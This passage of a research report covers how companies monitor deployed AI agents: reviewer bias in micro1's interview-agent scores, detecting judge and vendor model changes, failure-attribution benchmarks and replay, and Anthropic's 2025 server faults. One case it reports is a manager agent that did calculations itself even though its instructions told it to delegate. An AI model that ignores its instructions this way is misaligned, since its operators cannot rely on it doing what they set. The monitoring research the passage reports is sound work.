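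From March to August 2026, human reviewers scored 2,611 recorded interviews in 14 batches, about one every two weeks. Their checklist had nine parts, including delays, interruptions and sound quality. Zhang and Esposito averaged the nine parts into a stability index, measured in standard deviations. Reviewers also rated their overall impression of each interview from 1 to 10 and flagged critical failures. In 73% of the critical failures, sound and picture were badly out of sync.

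The study treats each score as the sum of three things:

$$y_{irt} = \theta_t + \gamma_r + \varepsilon_{irt}$$

Here $y_{irt}$ is the score that reviewer $r$ gives interview $i$ in batch $t$, $\theta_t$ is the state of the agent at that time, $\gamma_r$ is the reviewer's severity, and $\varepsilon_{irt}$ covers noise and the difficulty of that particular interview. The average score of a batch is then

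$$\bar y_t = \theta_t + \sum_r s_{rt}\,\gamma_r + \bar\varepsilon_t$$

where $s_{rt}$ is the share of the batch that reviewer $r$ scored. If those shares change, the average moves even when the agent doesn't.

Reviewer A scored every interview until 21 May, when Reviewer B joined and took about half of each batch. Because both then scored interviews from the same dates, a change in the agent can't explain a difference between their scores, as long as neither received harder interviews. B's scores were 0.79 standard deviations lower than A's. Batch alone explained 1.4% of the variation in the index, and adding reviewer raised that to 16.2%.

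Reviewer B's arrival hid most of the agent's improvement in the raw average. On 10 August B scored 43% of the batch, which lowered the average by about $0.43 \times 0.79 = 0.34$. The raw average had risen by only 0.13 since 9 May, while the index adjusted for reviewers had risen by 0.48. Over the whole period the raw trend was 0.002 standard deviations a month, which is indistinguishable from zero, so a manager who watched only the raw average would have concluded that months of engineering had achieved nothing. The adjusted trend was 0.102 a month, and Reviewer A's scores, which need no adjustment, rose by 0.124 a month. Zhang and Esposito put the total gain from late March to 10 August at 0.53.

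A single correction for reviewer B wouldn't suit every criterion. B was 1.40 standard deviations harsher than A on delays but only 0.13 harsher on the structure of the conversation, and the two agreed on whether the video froze. They differed most on matters of degree, such as how long a pause is too long. B also flagged critical failures less often than A. A team that always repaired the part with the lowest score might have worked on delays because B was strict about them.

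The adjustment assumes that B's severity was constant, but the gap ranged from 0.53 to 0.90 across the nine batches that A and B shared, which is more variation than chance would produce. If both reviewers had become steadily more lenient, the agent would also have appeared to improve.

Support tickets offer a partial check. From May to mid-September, the ratio of interview tickets to technical-issue tickets fell by about 10% a month, and the number of interview tickets per interview fell by about 7% a month. The total number of interview tickets did not fall, but the number of interviews roughly doubled. Many applicants who have a bad interview never complain, so Zhang and Esposito take the tickets only as evidence of the direction of change.

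### A jump with no deploy

Micro1's change log lists three production deploys that affected Zara's behaviour, on 12 April, 16 July and 29 July. The largest jump in the adjusted index, 0.34 standard deviations, came between the batches of 21 May and 1 June, seven weeks after the 12 April deploy.

Part of the jump may come from the adjustment. Reviewer B had just joined, and the gap between B and A was smaller than usual in those two batches, especially the later one. Correcting both batches by the average gap therefore inflates the agent's score slightly more on 1 June. By a rough calculation, this accounts for less than 0.1 of the 0.34 jump.

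Zhang and Esposito give three possible causes for shifts that the log doesn't explain. Someone may have changed a setting, a server or a table of prompts outside the code repository. The vendor may have updated the model behind its alias. Or the mix of applicants may have changed, since software jobs grew from 17% of interviews in March to 27% in May. The data can't distinguish between these causes, because the recordings include no information about the job or the applicant and the log covers only the repository. The late-May jump may also have come from the April deploy, if its full effect took several batches to appear.

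micro1 lacked the records needed to test these possibilities. A history of settings would show changes made outside the repository, and a job number on each recording would let reviewers compare interviews for the same kind of work. To detect a change in the vendor's model, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) offer a cheap test in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*. They repeatedly send the model the single letter "x" and record the probabilities it assigns to the first token of its answer. The probabilities vary a little from call to call, so they use a statistical test to check whether the averages have shifted.

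Chauvin and colleagues ran this test hourly for more than four months on 189 endpoints, each of which is one model served by one provider. They counted 36 likely changes at six of the ten providers. At GPT-4.1's prices, a year of hourly tests would cost about $0.14. The test doesn't show whether a model got better or worse, or whether the vendor changed the model or the hardware. It also works only on endpoints that return probabilities, which made up 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers' models.

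### How long an evaluation stays useful

The unexplained movement also limits how long micro1 can rely on its last evaluation. Zhang and Esposito estimate that, leaving out the three deploys, the index moves by a standard deviation of 0.086 in a week. The variance of a forecast then grows with the number of weeks $s$ since the last batch:

$$\text{variance} = P + qs$$

Here $q = 0.086^2 \approx 0.0074$, and $P$, the variance just after the last batch, is about 0.003. After five weeks the variance is about 0.04, a standard deviation of 0.20. That equals the largest change micro1 measured across a deploy, so by then it needed a new evaluation to tell whether a change of that size had happened.

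Because $q$ is uncertain, the five weeks could be anywhere from one to 21. The estimate also depends heavily on the late-May jump. When Zhang and Esposito treated that jump as a separate step, their estimate of the remaining weekly movement fell to zero. The index seems to have moved in a few steps, so a company could go months without a change or have one the day after an evaluation. Zhang and Esposito also derive a formula for how often to evaluate, but it needs costs they did not observe.

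### When the index missed the damage

The deploy of 12 April introduced a new voice model and a rewritten prompt, and replaced the code that selects the agent's synthetic speech. Zhang and Esposito compared the two batches before the deploy with the two after it. They found that the index rose by 0.20 standard deviations and the score for conversation structure by 0.37, but the rate of critical failures also rose, by 4.7 percentage points. A team that watched only the index would have counted the deploy as a success. The Agent Stability Index has the same problem, because good scores on some components can hide a collapse in others.

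The critical-failure rate, after adjustment and smoothing, rose from 2.8% in late March to a peak of 6.3% around 9 May, then fell to 2.5% in August. The deploy may have introduced a new fault while repairing old ones. The rise may also have come from a defect in the recording software. When an applicant lost the connection and rejoined, a second recording could overwrite the first, so reviewers may have blamed Zara for a damaged recording. The comparison also rests on only four batches. The rise in the index is statistically significant if all recordings are treated as independent ($p = 0.008$), but not if recordings from the same batch are treated as related ($p = 0.29$).

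The checklist almost entirely missed a decline that appeared in micro1's pre-release test version and never reached applicants. The average impression fell from 8.5 out of 10 in the four weeks before the decline to 3.9 at its lowest point, while the index fell only from 0.02 to −0.11. The checklist had no item for what the reviewer disliked. The decline began three weeks before engineers started changing how Zara reconnects after a dropped call, so those changes did not start it.

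A single reviewer gave nearly all of these pre-release scores, so Zhang and Esposito can't fully separate the reviewer's effect on the scores from the agent's. Impressions of the live version stayed flat over the same weeks, which makes a general change in reviewers' standards less likely.

The study also does not establish that evaluation made Zara better. Micro1 evaluated the whole deployment, so there was no unevaluated group for comparison, and no entry in the change log cites an evaluation finding. Reviewers' pay came to $7,806 a month. In September micro1 received about 428 fewer interview tickets than it would have if the ratio of interview tickets to technical tickets had stayed at its May level. The cost was $18 per avoided ticket only if the evaluation programme caused the whole reduction.

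### Breaking the score down

Supporters of monitoring can reply that nobody has to rely on a single number. Separating the scores by reviewer revealed the improvement at micro1, and separating them by checklist part showed where it was. The share of interviews with a fault in conversation structure fell from 63% to 23%. The parts that improved were broadly those that engineers had worked on, and no logged change addressed the four that didn't move. Dates helped too, since the index hardly moved when the vendor launched a new model on 23 April that micro1 did not adopt.

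For a changed mix of requests, the breakdown is simple arithmetic. Let $w_g$ be the share of requests in group $g$ in March and $s_g$ the success rate in that group, with $w'_g$ and $s'_g$ for April. The change in the overall success rate is

$$\sum_g (w'_g - w_g)\,s_g \;+\; \sum_g w'_g\,(s'_g - s_g)$$

The left-hand sum is the effect of the changed mix, and the right-hand sum is the effect of changed results on similar requests. If the shop's requests have become harder, the left-hand sum is −0.09 and the right-hand sum is zero. For general decline, a broken fifth or a stricter judge, the left-hand sum is zero and the right-hand sum is −0.09. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) applies the same idea to a model with 70% accuracy in West Virginia and 61% in Maryland.

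The mix of user prompts changes in practice. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) compares models trained on users' earlier prompts with models trained on prompts from the same period as the test. The more months there were between the earlier prompts and the test, the more often the model trained on them gave the worse answer.

The arithmetic works only if someone has chosen the right groups. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) describes software that automates part of the search for them. It first tests whether any sufficiently large subgroup has suffered an unacceptable drop in performance. If one has, the software lists variables that could explain the drop, and a human expert decides which of them is the real cause. A variable stays on the list unless the data rule it out, so a company with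 little data may get a long list.

Controlling for too few variables can reverse the result. *Beyond Simpson's Paradox* (2026) examines whether projects accept code from AI agents more often when the submission has a co-author. Across five agents combined, the acceptance rate was 26 percentage points lower for co-authored submissions. For four of the five agents separately, it was higher, by 33.5 points in Devin's case. Comparing submissions to the same project cut Devin's advantage to 1.6 points. Copilot's advantage was still 36.2 points within the same project, but only 4.8 points, which chance could explain, among submissions made in several steps. An investigator who only separated the agents would have credited co-authors with a large benefit that mostly disappeared in further comparisons.

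### Testing the judge

Li tested a way to tell a changed judge from a changed product in simulations where the right answer was known. The method uses a fixed set of 200 items that people have already graded, and the current judge regrades one of them for every five new items. A change in the agent or its customers can't affect those grades, so if the gap between the judge's grades and the human ones changes, the judge has changed.

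When Li gave the judge a stricter prompt, the method identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs on one dataset and in all 120 on another. In half of these runs, the product had also got worse. When both have changed, the method is designed to return "judge", because an altered judge's scores aren't reliable evidence about the product. The team still has to check the product afterwards.

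The size of the fixed set matters. With 50 items and one regrade for every 20 new items, the method wrongly attributed a simulated change of judge to the product in 48 of 60 runs on the first dataset. Li also tried a common alternative, repeating a standard statistical test each time a new grade arrives. This signalled a change in 75% of streams in which nothing had changed, because each repetition adds another chance of a false alarm.

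When the judge has changed, Zhang and Yang recommend correcting the scores if the new judge shifts them all in the same direction, grading everything again if it ranks the items differently, and not using it if it gives nearly everything the same score. They use about 200 calls to find out which of these applies. One of the three new judges they tested was clearly more lenient than its predecessor but could still discriminate between items, so a new judge can hide a real decline as well as create a false one. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested successive releases of one vendor's models and found that a newer judge is not necessarily more accurate.

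### What would settle how much a breakdown recovers

Ren and Ahn (2026), in *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation*, come close to measuring whether a falling score identifies its cause. They used logs of 8,537 exchanges between 1,136 users and SharpInsight, a business-analysis agent that their own team runs. They altered the logs of half the users, for example by blanking out answers or making users appear to repeat a request, and checked which of their measures raised an alarm. They repeated the test 300 times for each defect at each strength.

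The alarms usually came from the group of measures that matched the defect. Defects in the course of the conversation or in rule-following set off alarms in the other groups in at most 2% of runs. However, the alarms missed small defects. Ren and Ahn could detect a rise in failed answers 80% of the time only if the rate went up by at least 3.2 percentage points, from its normal 3.6% to 6.8%.

They also split the users at random into two halves 4,000 times, with no defect in either half. Tests that treated every exchange as independent found at least one false difference in 98% of the splits, because a few heavy users can shift a rate. Counting by user and recalibrating the thresholds reduced this to 4.5%. Any breakdown by group needs the same precautions, since a few users carry even more weight in smaller groups.

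But Ren and Ahn planted symptoms, so their experiment is good evidence that a breakdown can locate a symptom. It does not show how often an investigator could then find the cause, which is the point in dispute. A blank answer raises the same alarm whether it came from a faulty server, a bad prompt or a vendor's update.

An experiment with planted causes could test how well investigators can explain a falling score. Researchers would run many copies of an agent and secretly change one thing in some of them, such as the system prompt, the model version, a tool's data, the mix of requests or the judge, and leave the others unchanged. One team of investigators would get only the scores, broken down by group, judge and date. A second team would also get the change log and traces. The share of causes the first team identified correctly would show how much can be learned from the scores alone, and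 the second team's improvement on that share would show how much the change log and traces add.

*When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) uses part of this design. It injects faults into tool calls, model calls, guardrails and messages between agents, then tests whether software can detect a fault, name its type and locate it. However, the software works from records of the system's operation, and the faults don't include a changed judge or a different mix of customers.

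The experiment would also need copies with two changes at once, because a better agent and a stricter judge together can leave the score unchanged.

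## How accurately a failure can be traced to the step that caused it

A company that keeps traces can examine a single failed run, which it can't do with a score alone. Failure attribution means identifying the step, component or agent that caused the run to fail. In 2025, researchers began measuring how well software can do this. Methods from 2026 are much better than the first ones, but on most benchmarks they still name the wrong step more often than the right one.

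### Three answers for one bad refund

To test software that traces failures to their causes, researchers have people label the cause of each failed run and count how often the software gives the same label. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark for this, called Who&When, for systems in which several agents work together. It has 184 failed runs on questions that require web searches and file reading. Three experts recorded which agent was responsible for each failure, at which step it made the decisive mistake, and why. The work took 84 hours, or about 27 minutes a run. Each expert was unsure of 15% to 30% of the labels, and the three settled those cases by discussion.

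Zhang and colleagues call a mistake decisive if correcting it, and adjusting the later steps to match, would have turned the failure into a success. If a run contains several such mistakes, the earliest one counts. The experts judged which mistake was decisive by reading the logs, without rerunning a corrected version.

Later benchmarks define the decisive step differently. Suppose three agents handle the lamp refund. The first misreads the price as $140 at step 2. The second, whose job is to compare the amount with the order, approves it at step 4. The third pays at step 5. Under the Who&When definition, the decisive step is step 2. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) would place it at step 4, because the system could still have recovered until the second agent missed the error. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan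 and Streif, 2026) defines it as the earliest action that makes the right outcome impossible, which is the payment at step 5.

Each answer suggests a sensible repair, such as a clearer order record, a stricter checker or a cap on payments. But software that always identifies the misreading as the cause would be right under only the first of the three definitions.

Some failures have no decisive step in the last sense. For example, if the agent gives up and hands the customer to a person, a correct refund is still possible. Naagarajan and Streif checked 596 failed τ-bench runs by replay and found a decisive step in only 66 (11%). For the others, they adopted the convention of labelling the point where the agent gave up.

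Other benchmarks label the type of error, with or without its position. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) marks every error its labellers could find in 148 traces, 841 in total, or 5.7 per trace. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures into 14 types without naming a step. Its human labellers agreed with each other at 0.88 after refining the definitions, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, and a language model agreed with them at 0.77. The experts who labelled decisive steps for Chen and colleagues reached only 0.64 in their first round, on a similar scale. People seem to find it easier to agree on the type of failure than on where it began.

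### From the first results to those of 2026

In the first Who&When results, from May 2025, GPT-4o identified the agent responsible for the failure in 53.5% of runs when given the whole log at once. Its best result for identifying the step was 14.2% of runs, when given the log one step at a time, compared with about 11.6% for choosing a step at random. On the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, accuracy fell almost to zero. On TRAIL, also from May 2025, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 18% on research tasks and 5% on coding tasks for identifying both the type and the location of an error.

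*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compares its own method, SOAP, with several others on the same benchmarks. The table gives the share of failed runs in which each method named the labelled step. ErrorProbe has one model propose a diagnosis and another check it.

| Benchmark | GPT-4o reads the whole log | ErrorProbe with GPT-4o | SOAP with Qwen3.5-9B |
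|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, automatically built teams | 14.8% | 38.6% | 47.6% |
| Who&When, hand-built team | 6.9% | 21.8% | 34.5% |
| CORRECT-Error | 28.4% | 59.5% | 61.8% |
| TraceElephant, Captain-Agent | 16.3% | 27.1% | 35.7% |
| TraceElephant, Magentic-One | 5.8% | 28.3% | 23.2% |

Each test on the hand-built part of Who&When covered only 29 runs, so one more correct answer raises the score by 3.4 percentage points. *FALAT* (2026), which searches backwards through the dependencies between steps, reports 46.0% and 29.1% on the two parts of Who&When. Claude Sonnet 4, the strongest single model in that comparison, reached 38.8% and 18.9%.

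Steps after a mistake build on it and often look worse than the mistake itself, so a reader who looks for the most obviously bad step will tend to choose one that is too late. In one Who&When run, a wrong click at step 12 took the agent to an irrelevant page, and its attempts to recover also went wrong. SOAP is designed to address this problem.

SOAP gives each step $i$ a base score $S_i$ for how much it resembles an error, using a small model's internal representation of the text. It then passes part of the later steps' scores back to the steps they depend on:

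$$\tilde S_i = S_i + \gamma\,\frac{\sum_{t>i} w_{i,t}\,S_t}{\sum_{t>i} w_{i,t}}$$

The weight $w_{i,t}$ is the share of the small model's attention that goes to step $i$ when it processes step $t$, and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the later step's score is passed back. Suppose a misread price scores 0.3 and the failed payment that follows it scores 0.5. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the misreading's score rises to $0.3 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.55$, which is higher than the payment's. SOAP needs no labelled steps to build its scores, but Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues used labelled runs to choose settings such as $\gamma$.

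Accuracy also depends on what the trace contains. The TraceElephant benchmark, by Chen and colleagues, consists of 220 failed runs with everything each agent received, including prompts, messages and settings. Software that could search the traces identified the step that caused the failure in 30% of runs when it had the complete traces, but in only 17% when it had just the agents' outputs. Chen and colleagues also estimate that developers can't reliably identify the cause in at least 21% of the cases in Who&When, which contains only outputs.

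A method can sometimes score highly without reading the runs. On three groups of τ-bench runs, Naagarajan and Streif found that always naming the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time, because most of those agents had given up. A GPT-4o judge did worse, since it tended to pick an earlier cause. When Naagarajan and Streif told another judge that the give-up point counted as decisive, its accuracy on one group rose from 41% to 85%. That judge could already read the runs but had been using a different definition of the decisive step. On failures where replay could confirm the decisive step, always naming the last step did little better than chance.

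One recommendation is to report only a system's gain over the best simple rule, such as always naming the first step. On the automatically built agent teams in Who&When, that rule is right 16% of the time and the best published system 52%, a real gain of 36 percentage points.

### One failed run, examined in three ways

An investigator can read the trace, look for patterns across many traces, or change a step and run the task again. A failed run in *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) shows what each method can establish. The paper's benchmark simulates the back office of an online shop, and software checks each finished task against the correct refunds, emails and stock levels.

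In this run, the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was handling a customer's claim for late deliveries. It issued refunds between steps 39 and 42, emailed the customer at step 43, and declared the job finished at step 44. Each of these calls returned "ok". The run failed because the email was missing or incomplete.

Canale and Soulis gave 13 models the full trace of the run, told them it had failed, and asked each to name one step and a replacement action for it. Nine models proposed a different email at step 43, three proposed looking up an order at step 34, and one proposed a larger refund at step 42. The agreement among the nine doesn't prove that the email caused the failure, because they could all have made the same mistake.

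**Looking for patterns across runs.** In *Agentic AI Process Observability*, Fournier, Limonad and David ran a three-agent calculator application 290 times on the same formula and logged every tool call with its time. Their software used the order and timing of the calls to infer which calls depended on which and where the runs branched. The resulting graph showed that the manager agent did sums itself in most runs, although its instructions told it to delegate. In a few runs, an agent called the tool for parentheses even though the formula had none.

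If the shop ran the late-delivery claim 290 times in the same way, it might find that the email is usually wrong in runs where the agent skipped one order lookup. That would be a useful lead, but it would not show that the skipped lookup caused the error. The agent may have already confused two customers with the same name, and that confusion may have caused both the skipped lookup and the wrong email. In that case, forcing the lookup would not fix the email. Fournier and colleagues kept the input identical, which rules out differences between customers as an explanation but not differences that arise during a run.

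**Changing a step.** Canale and Soulis tested each suggestion in four stages:

1. Software repeats the recorded actions up to the chosen step and checks that every result matches the original exactly.
2. It carries out the replacement action.
3. The same agent continues from there on its own, five times.
4. Software does all this again with the agent's original action, as a placebo.

The score is the difference between the two success rates:

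$$\hat\rho(t, a') = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} Y_j(t, a') - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} Y_j(t, a_t)$$

Here $t$ is the chosen step, $a_t$ the original action, $a'$ the replacement, and $Y_j$ is 1 if the $j$th continuation succeeds and 0 if it fails.

Across the nine models, 43 of 45 continuations succeeded with a new email at step 43, compared with one in five with the original email. The larger refund at step 42 reduced successes from three of five continuations to none of five. Looking up a different order at step 34 produced three successes for two of the models, compared with none for the placebo. This is weak evidence, because a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in six if the lookup made no difference.

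In the placebo at step 42, the agent repeated its own refund, then wrote a fresh email, and succeeded three times out of five. The bad email was therefore partly due to chance, which no one could have known from reading the trace.

A cause, as defined at the start, is something whose removal would end the symptom. Reading and pattern-finding can identify candidates for removal, but only the replay tests them by removing them. Canale and Soulis acknowledge that a step whose replacement fixes the failure may not be the earliest cause. Replacing the poor email with a well-written one would satisfy this customer, whatever led the agent to write the poor one. To find out whether a vague instruction was responsible, the shop would have to change the instruction and rerun many claims.

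Other researchers use replay slightly differently. *CausalFlow* (2026) looks for small changes to a step that turn a failure into a success. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) draws a new action from the same model at a given step and measures how the outcomes shift, which doesn't require knowing the correct action. Its validation used artificial cases with known causes.

### How often a suggested repair works

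Across 62 failed runs, the best of the 13 models, Grok 4.7, raised the agents' success rate by 51.3 percentage points more than the placebo did. The worst, Claude Haiku 5.5, raised it by 32.3 points more. The uncertainty is about ten points either way, and after correction for the number of comparisons, no difference between two models was statistically significant. Haiku's figure rose to 47.4 points when Canale and Soulis let it reason for much longer.

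Scoring models on repair and scoring them on agreement gave quite different results. GPT-6 Astra came eighth, but it would have come first if the benchmark had rewarded models for choosing the step that most others chose. Always choosing the last step worked very well on τ-bench but poorly here. When Canale and Soulis forced GPT-6.1 Sol to do it, its score fell from 45.2 to 28.1.

When software restarted runs at random steps with the agent's own action, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. A benchmark without this placebo would have counted those successes in favor of the diagnosis.

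These results come from failures that suit the method. Canale and Soulis kept a failure only if the agent failed at least two of three fresh attempts and seldom recovered on replay. Of the 124 failures they tested, 62 qualified. The agent might well have avoided the others on another try, and such failures also happen in a real shop. Canale and Soulis also deliberately used small models as agents. When they tried a stronger one, Qwen 3.8 Flash, it completed 92% of its tasks at the first attempt, and none of its failures was stable enough to use. As agents improve, correcting a single step may reliably prevent a smaller share of their failures.

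### What stands in the way

**Identical runs differ.** Fournier and colleagues cite studies that found notable instability even at temperature zero, where the model should always choose the likeliest word. One reason is that servers process many customers' requests together, which can change the order in which numbers are added and therefore how they are rounded. A tiny difference in rounding can change which word is likeliest, and that word affects the rest of the run. Companies that rent a model normally can't prevent this, but those that run their own can force the arithmetic to come out the same each time, which usually makes the model slower.

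The alternative is to accept the randomness and average over it, as ReplayRCA does. This takes many runs. If an action makes no difference and the agent succeeds half the time, the success rates of two sets of five runs will typically differ by about 30 percentage points. With sets of 50 runs, the typical difference is about 10 points.

ReplayRCA can restore its simulated shop exactly because the shop is a small data structure. In a real shop, by the time of the replay, the order has changed, the refund has left the account and the policy page may have been rewritten. Restoring the earlier state would require a copy of everything the agent could read or change at the time. Storing the old tool results, as Vispute and Kadam propose, works only until the altered run makes a tool call whose result wasn't stored.

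The tests also need a simulated customer, and Naagarajan and Streif found that the choice of model for this role can affect results considerably. They tested a monitor that detects failed runs from their text, using a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.81 when GPT-4o played the customers and 0.55 when a smaller open model did.

**Several steps can contribute to one failure.** Naagarajan and Streif counted more than one labelled error in 81% of the TRAIL traces they examined, so naming a single decisive step often means choosing among several. *Causal Agent Replay* divides the credit among corrections with Shapley values, a method from game theory. It adds the corrections in every possible order and averages how much each one contributes when it is added. Suppose that correcting either the misread price or the careless check would have saved the refund. Each correction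 then gets half the credit, because only the first one added changes the outcome. If both corrections are needed, each again gets half, because the outcome changes only when the second is added. The shop needs one repair when either correction is enough and two when both are needed, but it can't tell from the shares alone which case it is in.

**Odd steps are common in runs that succeed.** *How GUI Agents Fail* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) introduces GraceBench, which tests agents that operate phone apps by tapping and typing. The researchers mapped each of ten apps as a graph of screens and the actions that lead from one to another. They then recorded 3,718 runs on video and had models label each step as on the path, going nowhere, leaving the path or returning to it. People checked a sample of the labels. In 51% of the successful runs, the agent had left the path or gone round in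 a loop, so a detour in a failed run is not necessarily what caused the failure. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded most often but was the worst at recovering once it had left the path.

Experts disagree about which step caused a failure even when they have complete traces, as the 0.64 agreement on steps in TraceElephant shows. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore collects expert labels from several perspectives and scores software against all of them instead of a single answer. *MAESTRO* (2026) reports that model judges also disagreed about why runs had failed, even when given identical inputs and definitions.

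### The agent's own explanation

There are reasons to doubt an agent's own explanation of a failure, even though asking for one would be the easiest way to look for the cause. In tests by Rabanser and colleagues, models' stated confidence hardly helped to predict which research questions they would get wrong, and an agent that can't detect its own failure is unlikely to be able to explain it. Of the failures that *MAESTRO* examined, 75% were silent, meaning the system returned a plausible but unusable answer and raised no error.

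Fournier and colleagues describe a case in which a model gave a plausible but incomplete explanation. In their calculator application, sometimes the calculator agent did the addition that followed a division, and sometimes the manager did. They showed this difference and the application's instructions to Llama 3.3 70B, the model on which the agents ran, and asked which instruction accounted for it. The model pointed to the rule about the order of operations, which explains why an addition follows a division but not why the manager did it. The manager could do the addition because it still had access to the tools, and Fournier and colleagues recommend removing that access in its settings.

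A second copy of a model can still be good at catching the first copy's mistakes. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash produced about two thirds of the 62 failures in ReplayRCA. In another test, Canale and Soulis had the same model watch the failing runs as they unfolded and let it replace one irreversible action in each. These replacements raised the success rate by 43.5 points, nearly as much as the best supervisor did. But the copy was reading a transcript like any other reader, so the result is not evidence that agents have special knowledge of their own reasons.

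Canale and Soulis did not ask agents to explain their own runs. Their method could test such explanations if the agent had to name a step to change and a replacement action. Replaying the run with that change would show whether it helps more than the placebo, and comparing it with an outside model's suggestion would show whether the agent's explanation contains information the outside model lacks.

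### Accurate enough for what

Even modest accuracy saves some time for a person debugging a run. Suppose an engineer needs 30 minutes to find the cause unaided, close to what the Who&When experts needed, and 5 minutes to check a suggestion. If the suggestion is right with probability $a$, the expected time is $5 + 30(1-a)$ minutes, so the suggestion saves time when $a$ is above one in six. The engineer saves about 4 minutes per run at 30% accuracy and about 10 at 50%. The gain disappears if the engineer sometimes accepts a plausible wrong answer.

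An approximate location may be enough for this purpose. On the hand-built Who&When runs, GPT-4o chose a step within five steps of the labelled one 43% of the time. Getting that close is useful in a log of a hundred steps.

Errors in tracing single runs matter less when a team is deciding which part of a system to work on, as long as they cancel out across runs. All three of the original Who&When methods correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures, although they were usually wrong about the step. Errors that lean in one direction don't cancel out. The software that Chen and colleagues tested on Magentic-One found the right step in 52% of failures that began in the last third of a run, but in only 8% of those that began in the first third. Most of Magentic-One's failures begin early, with a bad plan, so a team that counted the software's answers could easily spend its time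 on the web-browsing steps where the bad plan became visible rather than on planning.

Choosing which runs a person should review requires detecting failures but not tracing them to a step, and detection is hard when failures are rare. Naagarajan and Streif's best single monitor uses the model's internal states, and they set it to flag 10% of good runs. At that setting, one flag in four is correct if 5% of runs fail, and about one in 17 is correct if 1% fail. They recommend using such a monitor to rank runs for human review, and recording its alerts so that nobody can quietly discard the failures.

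Intervening while an agent works is a separate skill from explaining a failure afterwards. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the better models at repairing finished runs in ReplayRCA, with 45.2 points, but the weakest of the five that Canale and Soulis tried as live supervisors, with 30.6. It often intervened early and made the agent read something, after which the agent could repeat its mistake. The best supervisor, Gemini 3.8 Flash, intervened in 59 of 62 failing runs and 2 of 25 good ones. At those rates, a shop where 5% of runs fail would see about 48 justified and 76 unnecessary interventions per 1,000 runs. The unnecessary ones did almost no harm in the simulation, but at a real shop each might keep a customer waiting.

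Automatic repair depends more on being able to replay a failed run than on guessing the cause accurately the first time. A team that can restore the state of a failed run could try several suggested corrections in a copy and apply one only if it does better than the placebo. Using the best of the 13 models' suggestions for each ReplayRCA failure would have brought the success rate to 72%, against 56% for Grok alone. The 72% is optimistic because Canale and Soulis chose the best suggestions after seeing the results.

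Some decisions can't be tested on a copy of the system first, such as demanding compensation from the model's vendor or telling a customer whose fault a wrong refund was. For these decisions, an attribution method that is right half the time is little use unless a replay supports its answer, and the shop can run that replay only if it saved the state of its systems before it issued the refund.

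## What it took to notice and explain real regressions

Researchers who test failure attribution start with runs they already know have failed. A company with a live agent has to notice the failures first, and supporters of monitoring, specifications and provenance disagree about which kind of record is best for noticing them. A few published accounts of real regressions offer some evidence, because they give dates for the change, the complaints, the diagnosis and the repair. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote the most detailed ones, about their own products.

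### Three server faults at once

In early August 2025, users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic could not distinguish these complaints from normal variation in feedback. It opened an investigation only in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent, and found three faults in the software and servers that run its models.

| Fault | Began | Effect | Repaired |
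|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | 5 August | Some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for very long inputs, and the answers were worse | 4 September |
| Misconfigured servers | 25 August | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, or obvious syntax errors in code | 2 September |
| Compiler bug | 25 or 26 August | The likeliest next token sometimes dropped out of consideration | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 |

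The routing error at first affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread traffic across servers, which sent many more requests to the wrong ones. The share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in that period had at least one message sent to the wrong server. Routing was also "sticky", so a user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to stay there for the rest of the conversation.

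Anthropic's usual checks, which included benchmarks, spot checks by engineers and releases to a small group of users first, did not show the decline. Anthropic says its evaluations were noisy and that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so a test of the final result doesn't detect them.

The fault was probably harder to notice because it affected only a small share of requests. Suppose a misrouted request succeeded 60% of the time instead of 80%. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the overall success rate would fall by 0.16 percentage points, and Anthropic would need about 250,000 graded requests to distinguish that from chance. Even in the worst hour, the overall rate would fall by only 3.2 points. But a user stuck on the wrong server would see the failure rate double from 20% to 40%. Some users could therefore notice the fault more easily than the company could, while others reported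 nothing wrong.

Complaints jumped on 29 August, but nobody at Anthropic immediately connected them with that day's traffic change because it seemed ordinary. The company had no clear way to match complaints to recent changes. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. Anthropic says specific examples from users helped it isolate the faults, but it doesn't describe how it traced the routing error.

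A workaround had hidden the compiler bug for months. In December 2024, engineers noticed that servers with TPUs, Google's AI chips, occasionally dropped the most likely token, and they added the workaround. In August 2025, they traced the dropped tokens to two parts of the calculation that used different numerical precision. They rewrote the code and removed the workaround, thinking they no longer needed it. This exposed a deeper fault in a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens quickly, which sometimes returned completely wrong results.

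The bug appeared intermittently, depending on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on. Engineers isolated it in a short program that gave correct results on ordinary processors. They never reproduced it on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there too, as a precaution.

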